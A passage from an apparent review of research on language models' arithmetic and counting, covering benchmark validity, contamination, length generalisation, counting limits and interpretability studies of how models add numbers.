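Blaming the test too readily makes it impossible to show that a model lacks a skill, because any failure can be put down to the prompt, the tokens or the lack of room for working. Such an explanation is reasonable only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. If grouped digits stop models from multiplying, models that receive single digits should do much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both receive single digits, yet with little or no reasoning they got only 21% and 14% of Kreitner and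 colleagues' multiplications right, about the same as models that receive groups. Single digits may help, as they did in the 117-million-parameter models, but they are not enough for reliable multiplication.

Before counting a failure as evidence that a model lacks a skill, the tester should show that the model can do everything else the test requires, and should allow it any aids the claim assumes. GPT-5's score of 14.2% is fair evidence against the claim that it can multiply long numbers without writing out the steps, but not against the claim that it can multiply them at all.

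The test of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably multiply long numbers was close to fair, and the model failed it. With long reasoning, it sorted lists of similar numbers correctly 99.8% of the time, so it could read them, follow instructions and write them out. It used an average of nearly 12,000 tokens per multiplication and still got more than half of them wrong. GPT-5 got 97.8% right, so the problems and the marking were not at fault. Anyone who thinks Gemini 2.5 Pro could multiply long numbers reliably has to identify another obstacle and show that removing it helps. One possible obstacle is the 32,768-token limit on its reasoning, which may have been too low for some problems.

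### Questions and numbers seen before

By November 2025, leading models could say how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that slight variations on the question could still cause errors. Misspelling the word with an extra r and adding a distracting parenthesis made Gemini answer incorrectly. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often models fail. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. If so, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters, and a test that once understated models' ability may now overstate it.

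The presence of test questions in training text is called contamination. To measure how much familiar numbers help even when the question is new, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appeared in the text, then calculated

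performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, with a gap of 78 percentage points between problems with common numbers and those with rarer ones. On addition it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training text.

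Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any method, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-J's accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and by 23, which is hard to explain if it used one reliable method for both. It had almost no gap between frequent and rare numbers when it converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. A general procedure would produce this pattern, which suggests that a model can have one for an easy task while relying on narrower rules for a harder one.

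### Rewritten and freshly written problems

In 2024, two teams measured how much of models' success on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, came from contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k. The new problems were no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K.

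Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families. Scores tended to drop further for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word, which suggests they had memorised some of them. The best models' scores hardly dropped. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination had inflated its score but didn't account for most of it.

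In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. When the team added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, scores fell by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training text and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

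The first result has become weaker since. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison and found quite different drops for some models:

| Model | Drop first reported (points) | Drop when repeated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 24.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Phi-2 | 11.6 | 20.3 |

All four models still scored lower on the new versions, but they were all tested on the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model's score would drop even if none had memorised anything. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers also changes the mathematical problem. The evidence of memorisation is stronger for Phi-2 because it also did worse on GSM1k.

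The errors caused by irrelevant clauses are better evidence of a real weakness, but a model can struggle to decide which facts matter and still be able to reason. School problems rarely include useless details, so a student could come to expect every number to matter and make the same mistake.

A test is more informative if it records which wrong answer a model gives. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that changes one number in each question a model can already answer without written reasoning. A model that has memorised the original answer may repeat it, while one that works out the problem should give a new answer. Repeating the old answer is much clearer evidence of memorisation than a lower score.

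These 2024 results describe models that are now out of date. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics contest with new problems every year, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0%, compared with 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Memorised GSM8K questions can't explain that gain. But newly generated puzzles could still be hard for models of that generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.7% on the 1,054 abstract puzzles in *A2RBench* (2026). On a subset of 108, GPT-5 did better than the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which would be unusual if models gained the skill in a sequence of stages. GPT-5 also used the most tokens, and the paper attributes the difference to the amount of reasoning and the choice of strategy, not to a simple order of capability.

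### What a benchmark measures

A test that hides or overstates a skill has poor construct validity. A construct is something that researchers can't observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. They check a test of it partly by comparing its scores with those from other tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains two such checks. Scores on tests of the same construct should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). If scores on an arithmetic test tracked reading scores more closely than they tracked scores on other arithmetic tests, the test would probably be measuring reading.

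Benchmark designers often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review, covers 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences and examined by 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Four in five benchmarks used exact match for at least some scoring. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

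The review recommends that designers define what they want to measure, keep other difficulties out of the test, choose representative problems, and acknowledge the limits of reused material. It also recommends that they prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and explain why the test is valid. Several of these steps would have helped in the cases above. For example, testing other necessary skills separately, as the sorting task does, helps to show that a model's failure at multiplication fairly reflects its ability to multiply. The review covers only conference papers, so it misses many benchmarks made by companies, and its experts agreed only moderately when two of them rated the same paper.

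The researchers applied their recommendations to GSM8K and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination had probably raised scores over time. They were more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic.

They also warn that AIME's problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, since contestants can't use calculators. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88.0% on AIME but only 42.2% on Kreitner and colleagues' multiplications, even with long reasoning. A student who did that well at AIME could almost certainly do long multiplication on paper.

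## Counting and adding past the familiar range

Longer numbers and longer lists are a good test for a general procedure because the same rule applies even when the cases are unfamiliar. In column addition, each column combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Anyone who knows these and works from right to left can add numbers of any length. Counting is simpler still, since each new item raises the total by one. A patchwork of heuristics has no rule that covers every length, and adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of possible sums by 100.

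Only the developers of commercial models know where the familiar range ends, so the cleanest tests use models that researchers trained themselves.

### Sums just beyond the trained length

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that no finite set of examples fixes a single rule. The researchers further trained several open models on sums up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer ones. The table shows the percentage of sums that four of these models got exactly right.

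| Model | Most digits in training | Trained lengths | One or two digits more | Three or four digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

A shortage of memory is unlikely to explain these collapses, because each model's memory limit would have had to fall, by coincidence, just past the longest length it was trained on.

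However, the models had little or no training on digits in the extra positions, so they may have failed to line the numbers up. When the researchers labelled each digit with its column, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 0% to 73% on sums with one or two extra digits, and from 0% to 34% with three or four. The labels contain no rule for carrying, so much of the original failure came from failing to track which column each digit was in. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the ability to represent longer numbers from the ability to add them.

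Improving the model's internal information about numbers helped less. With an additional training method, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state 85% of the time, up from 13%. The model still got only 27% of sums right when they had one or two extra digits, and almost none when they had three or four.

### Having a rule and carrying it out

If a model fails because it never found the rule, giving it the rule should help. Barman and colleagues wrote an addition rule into the prompt. The model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits and repeat. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero.

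Qwen3-32B's decline is roughly what occasional random slips would produce. Its 90% score after five steps implies that each step succeeds about 97.9% of the time, which would give 48% after 35 steps. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its fall to zero needs another explanation. But even Qwen3-32B may not have been following the supplied rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct record of every step, so it probably reached many of the others another way.

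In another experiment, Barman and colleagues separated finding a rule from applying it. They took 214 school word problems from GSM8K and paired each with a new problem of the same structure. One original problem is about selling eggs, and its counterpart is about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. A model first had to write a formula for the original problem, here (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula to solve the new one, whose answer is $3,485.

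Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored about the same when they solved the new problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%). When they had to write and apply a formula, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, and these scores dropped to 43.5% and 30.4% when the new problems used much larger numbers. Qwen3-32B had written the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied the formula correctly in 181 of those cases with ordinary numbers but in only 90 with the largest ones, so in the other 101 it had found the right structure but failed in the calculation.

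### Counting past the longest training list

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained small networks to write a running total after each item in a sequence. A transformer trained to count up to 50 items could not give 51 as the length of a 51-item sequence, even though it had separately learned the order of the number words, including that 51 comes after 50.

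Next, they started some training sequences from a number other than zero, so that the models trained on larger numbers without seeing longer lists. A four-layer transformer with one common method of encoding position then counted longer lists with 98.9% accuracy. With the other four methods, accuracy was between 46% and 84%. When the model had to keep separate totals for several symbols, the method that had worked best reached only 52.5%, while a transformer with no position encoding scored 100%. These are the best results from five training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

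Older recurrent networks could count past their training range on every task. They read one item at a time and update a running state, so they process the 51st item the same way as the 50th. A transformer processes all the items in parallel and can perform successive steps only from one layer to the next. Newer recurrent designs, which give up some step-by-step processing to train faster, did worse than the older ones. Some networks can therefore learn to count without limit from short lists, and the transformers' difficulty comes at least partly from their design.

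### A digit the models had never used

Numbers can also fall below the familiar range. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 short problems with the digits 1 to 9, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10 and 20. They then tested the models on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

None of the models learned to do this, including one with 124 million parameters that first trained on ordinary English text without numerals or arithmetic. Two open models with a billion parameters also failed when the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits. But after 64 training examples with zero, the model trained on English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and after 1,024 it got over 90% right. It needed about half as many examples as a model of the same size that had not trained on English.

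This failure is weak evidence against a general procedure for adding the other digits, because a rule for adding 1 to 9 doesn't specify what a new symbol means. A person who had never seen zero might well fail too. The comparison with other digits is more informative. When Zeng and colleagues withheld each digit in turn, the models performed best with those in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. In base 8, the hardest were 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that models fill gaps between familiar digits more easily than they go beyond either end. They support this with the finding that a missing middle digit had more close neighbours among the models' internal codes for digits than one at either end.

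### Sums of up to 100 digits

Commercial models can add much longer numbers than these small ones, though not reliably. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's own Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

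All the models without code execution became much less accurate on longer sums, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 did well by comparison, scoring roughly 70% or more at every length. The version of Gemini that could run code was far more accurate, but it usually used a short program to do the addition. It made mistakes when it didn't use a program or when it copied the result wrongly.

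Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. One kind was misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum.

In a close-carry error, the model makes the wrong decision about a carry when a column adds up to 9 or 10. Take 347 + 256:

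1. The units give 7 + 6 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
2. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The hundreds give 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 603.

A model that misses the carry from the tens writes 5 in the hundreds place and may answer 503. Models write answers from left to right, so without written working the model must choose between 5 and 6 before writing the other digits. Here the choice depends on the units, because 4 + 5 reaches 10 only with the carry from 7 + 6.

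| Model | Share of mistakes of these two kinds |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's came from misaligning the numbers. Tokenization explains part of the misalignment. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group.

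Bie and colleagues propose a simple account of the close-carry errors. Each time a model reaches a close carry, it has the same probability p of getting it wrong, whatever happened earlier in the sum. With n close carries, it gets all of them right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so a model that gets each one wrong 2% of the time would get all of them right in 74% of these sums. To test the account, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and recorded how many carries each model got right before its first error. The results often came close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, and GPT-5 made so few of these errors that its results hardly test the account.

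If the account is right, the models do much the same thing at every position in a long number, as a general procedure would require. But their errors cluster in columns that add up to around 9 or 10, whereas someone who follows column addition and occasionally forgets a carry should forget it as often when a column adds up to 17 as when it adds up to 10. This suggests that the models estimate whether a column is large enough to carry and go wrong when the sum is close to 10.

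All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the error rates may not apply to current models. Many of the newer models have been tested on counting.

### How far 205 models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many identical items each of 205 models could count. They asked each model how many times "a" occurred in a sequence such as a, a, a, a, and told it to return only one integer. The sequence started at one item and grew by one each time, up to 3,000. Models could not use tools.

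A model may slip once at 30 items and then count correctly to 50, so the first mistake is a poor measure of its limit. Dai and Fan instead look for the length that best divides mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. Suppose that a model has answered n questions. For a cut after the first k, let c₁ be the number of right answers before the cut and c₂ the number after it. The proportions of right answers are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of the record is

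ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The counting capacity is the k that makes this largest, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ below it. For example, suppose a model counts up to 50 items correctly except for slips at 30 and 41, then gets only one of the next ten lengths right, at 53. A cut at 50 has a log-likelihood of −11.6, and a cut at 53 has −14.2. A cut just before the slip at 30 isn't allowed, because the model also gets most of the later answers right. Its counting capacity is therefore 50. To check that there is a real boundary, the method also requires the log-likelihood of the two-part description to exceed that of a single constant accuracy by more than ln n. Here the difference is 16.9, and the threshold is 4.1.

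The researchers made 296 measurements, because they tested many models with reasoning mode both on and off. In every measurement that reached a clear result, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on.

Accuracy falls abruptly near a model's capacity. Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317, and in repeated tests its accuracy was still at least 80% at 313 items but fell to 20% by 345. Most models failed over a similarly narrow range relative to their capacity. When the researchers repeated the tests, capacities usually came out close to the original values. But a single measurement could differ from others of the same model by 20–30%, so the researchers don't interpret differences of that size between models.

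Median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. That is a 1.6-fold rise over a period in which the amount of text models could accept grew about 80-fold. The 2023 figure comes from only four models, and measured from 2024 the capacity doubled. Within one family, progress could go sharply backwards, as these results with reasoning off show:

| Model | Counting capacity |
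|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 |

The fall from 618 to 158 is much too large to be measurement noise. GPT-5.5 could also count only about half as far as GPT-5.4. If counting several hundred items were a stage that models reach and then build on, later models should not have lost it.

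### What the wrong counts look like

Beyond their capacity, models often gave round numbers or answers that were off by a fixed amount, such as 50 or 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a capacity of about 350. In one test, 32 of its 47 errors beyond that capacity were exactly 100 too low, and it usually had the last digit right. The same error appeared when it wrote the answer in words or as separate digits, so the error did not come from writing the final number. It may have come from the model's reasoning text, for example if it counted in groups and missed one.

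Reasoning mode generally didn't help. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the models wrote a median of 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven models gained more than half their original capacity, and two lost more than a third. Sixteen ran out of tokens with reasoning on, but quadrupling the limit brought the median gain to only one item.

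The researchers' explanation is that a model can't link a written total to a place in a row of identical items. If it writes "40 so far", nothing in the sequence marks where the 41st item is. Models did much better when each step had its own label. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only about 90 items but could follow a chain of about 300 words in which each word pointed to the next.

This explanation is incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5 could also copy the sequence exactly up to 448 items. In principle, it could have counted far beyond 90 by writing the items out again with a number beside each one and reading off the last number. In many of the reasoning texts, the model tried something like this, but its numbered list no longer matched the original, and it stopped at a round total or carried on past the end. In 434 of 697 texts that ended in a wrong answer, the visible reasoning didn't lead to the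 number the model gave.

Dai and Fan chose counting as a simple case of keeping track of a long task, but they say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for such work. They also call the test artificial and warn that commercial models may receive hidden instructions.

### When the items change

A general counting procedure should work equally well with any separator. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by the section sign (§). Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 370 to 42 after the same change. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, counted 351 with commas and 349 with section signs.

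Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models accounted for about 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), while the choice of combination accounted for only 6%. The other 18% came from noise and from changes of combination that affected some models more than others. The ranking of models was therefore fairly stable, even though changing the separator could greatly reduce an individual model's capacity.

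The meaning of the items may matter as well. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and emojis, without duplicates. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 differed by 41 percentage points between its best and worst categories. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

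The two smaller gaps could be chance. Judging by the reported figures, each category had about 80 lists. With that many, a model that is right half the time in all six categories would typically show a gap of about 14 points between its best and worst. The gap for o3 is much too large to be chance. Telling o3 which separator the list used, or putting tags around each item, made almost no difference, and more reasoning tended to widen the gap.

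Ríos-García and colleagues also matched the lists by number of tokens, and the gap grew for every model except o3. But matching by tokens puts more items in the lists whose items are short, which makes those lists harder to count, so it isn't clear that meaning caused the increase. Their results from further training are more suggestive, because training copies of one model on different datasets unrelated to counting changed which categories it counted well. When models had a Python tool, accuracy rose but the gap between categories widened, although Python's counting doesn't depend on what the items mean.

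### Whether people would do any better

People also lose count of long rows of identical things, so a model's failure at 50 items may seem unremarkable. Dai and Fan tested no people and say only that a person with a pencil has no limit. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a person can cross off each item on the page, while a model can only write notes after the sequence. Without a pencil, many people would probably lose count in a row of 300 a's, and nobody would conclude that they can't count.

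The pattern of failure is a better basis for comparison than the limit. Suppose a person uses a sound method, has the same small chance of slipping at each item, and counts 317 items correctly half the time. That person would count about 100 items correctly 80% of the time and about 740 items correctly 20% of the time. Claude Fable 5's success rate fell from 80% to 20% between 313 and 345 items. Random slips at a constant rate can't produce such a sudden drop. People may also have sudden limits when they count silently, but only an experiment with the same sequences could show whether they do.

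The objection shows that failing to count 500 identical items is poor evidence that a model has no method for counting. But it doesn't explain why a model can count 89 items separated by commas and only 19 separated by section signs. A person might find the section signs a little unpleasant to read, but would be very unlikely to lose count four times sooner because of them.

### Which explanation fits the errors

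Models might fail past the familiar range because they lack a general procedure, carry one out unreliably, or run out of memory.

The best evidence that models lack a general procedure is that the performance of Barman and colleagues' small models collapsed just past the trained length. Column labels reduced the collapse but didn't remove it. Results that depend on irrelevant details, such as the separator in a list or the kind of thing being counted, also suggest that models lack a general procedure. Those results could also mean that a model has a sound way of counting but sometimes misreads the list, although the tags around each item should have prevented that in o3's case.

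On long sums, commercial models look more as if they are applying a general method unreliably. GPT-5 gets most random 60-digit sums right, although they are almost certainly new to it. Rules tied to particular numbers could not achieve this, so the model must apply something similar across many columns. The roughly constant error rate at close carries in other models supports the same conclusion for them. The method may still differ from column addition, since the errors cluster where a column's total is close to 10.

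A memory limit fits the sudden failures in counting better than random slips do, and it would explain why models do well when each step has its own label. But a model that had learned to count only up to a certain length would also fail suddenly, and outsiders don't know how long the lists in commercial training data are. Dai and Fan looked for a shared memory limit by giving two models another task to do while they counted. For each model, only one kind of extra task clearly lowered capacity compared with ordinary counting, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash the effect was hard to distinguish from that of adding more text. Claude Sonnet 5 can also copy 448 items, so it can keep its place in a sequence much longer than any it can count. Its counting limit of about 90 therefore probably comes at least partly from how it counts rather than how much it can hold.

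## How models compute counts and sums internally

A model's errors on long sums and long lists can show that its method is unreliable, but very different methods can produce the same errors. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can study the method more directly. A transformer keeps an internal state for each token, stored as a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that state. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks then process each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a score for every possible next token.

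### Reading the state and changing it

A probe is a simple external model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a language model's internal state. To find out whether the language model represents the length of a list, they record its state on many lists, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the information is present, but the language model may not use it, in which case changing that information would not change the model's answer. A probe can also pick up something that merely rises with the count, such as the length of the prompt.

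An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers might save the state for 23 while a model processes 23 + 14, then insert it while the model processes 31 + 14. If the answer changes from 45 to 37, the inserted state carries the number that the model adds. Researchers can also switch off part of the model. Either way, they need to make a similar but irrelevant change for comparison, because damage almost anywhere can make an answer wrong. If the answer stays the same, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may perform the same function.

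### Sums made of waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then looked at the answer each of its 48 layers would have given. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

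The model's scores for the possible answers behave like a sum of waves along the number line. For 15 + 93, a slow wave favours numbers of roughly the right size. A faster wave, which repeats every 10 numbers, peaks at 98, 108, 118 and so on, and one that repeats every 2 favours even numbers. A simplified score for a candidate answer c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2π(c − 108)/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 520.

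The correct answer, 108, scores 4. 107 scores about 1.1, but 118 scores 3.99, because the three fast waves peak there too and the slow wave has barely begun to fall. The real model has more waves and weights them unequally, but a method like this should still avoid errors of one more easily than errors of ten.

To test whether the model used the waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its attention heads, its feed-forward blocks or both. The table shows the percentage of sums it then got right.

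| Waves removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads only | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Without slow waves in the feed-forward blocks, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention heads, its errors were smaller than 6. This is good evidence that one part of the computation estimates the size of the answer and another determines its last digit.

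The model had learned its wave-like number codes from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums alone, it developed no such waves, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 scored 54% when it learned addition from scratch, but 100% when it started with number codes from the model trained on text. A skill can therefore depend on something a model learned long before the skill appeared in its answers.

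The evidence about commercial models is much weaker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's errors on these sums were all multiples of 10, so Zhou and colleagues suggested that these models use waves too. But forgetting a carry in column addition also produces an answer that is off by 10 or 100.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar codes in three models that had received no extra training on sums: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They asked for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Each number's code is approximately a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In symbols, the code for a number a is built from

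a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which makes nine quantities in all. To add two numbers, a model could rotate by one angle and then the other, as the small network trained on modular addition did. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
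| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight line rules out 195. As in the small network, one circle would not be enough, because neighbouring numbers on the last circle are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced a number's real state with its helix approximation. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 86% as much as inserting the complete state did, compared with only 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the final token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert that helix into an answer.

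Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the model represents the two numbers and their sum as helices, but they could not isolate the rotation itself, so the model might compute the sum in some other way. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they say that rotation may be one of several methods working together. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so the results don't show that it adds three-digit numbers in the same way.

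### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues also found a bag of heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. About 200 neurons (the individual units inside feed-forward blocks) per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for basic arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, they could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule, such as being active when one of the numbers was even.

They then switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many problems because other rules supported the same answer. Accuracy fell much further when they instead switched off neurons chosen according to all the rules that applied to a particular problem. Switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero.

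Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia's saved checkpoints to follow the rules through training. More and more of the final model's rule neurons appeared between 23,000 and 143,000 updates. On average, those already present at a checkpoint accounted for 79% of what all the rules contributed there. Knocking out a problem's rules did as much damage at early checkpoints as at later ones, so there was no sign that the model had first used a different method. However, 23,000 updates was the earliest checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, so the analysis would have missed an abrupt change before then.

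### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke its internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and worked out which features influenced which. For 36 + 59 they found two paths running side by side:

1. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to one for a sum near 92.
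2. On the precise path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to one for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results together gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The rough path's estimate has to be off by less than 5. If it had given 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by ten.

Nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying a 1. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, then carrying the 1 into the tens column. Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and its ability to do them developed separately in training, so its account is very weak evidence of how it added the numbers.

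The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a list of citations, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. One memorised entry in an addition table can therefore be useful in many situations, although the model also has to recognise that a citation calls for addition.

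### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but it is also part of a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. One that favours results between 150 and 180 contributes to the estimate of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons followed waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix plausibly describes how the model stores numbers, while the rules describe how individual neurons use what is stored. Claude's two paths divide the work in the same way as GPT-2's slow and fast waves.

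Nikankin and colleagues still regard the wave account as only part of the mechanism, and the wave and rule accounts differ on how general the mechanism is. Rotation would work for every pair of numbers on the circles, with errors coming from noise, whereas a collection of rules could leave some problems uncovered. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such gaps, but the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, slightly more applicable rules than those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer less total support. Noisy rotation could have the same effect, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement.

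These studies cover only numbers that fit into one token. To add longer numbers, a model has to line up several tokens and pass carries between them. A transformer can learn to do this. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model, trained only to add multi-digit numbers, whose whole method the researchers verified. When they built it into a larger network and trained that network to subtract as well, it reused much of the addition circuitry. Nobody has verified a comparable method in a model trained on ordinary text.

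### A running count

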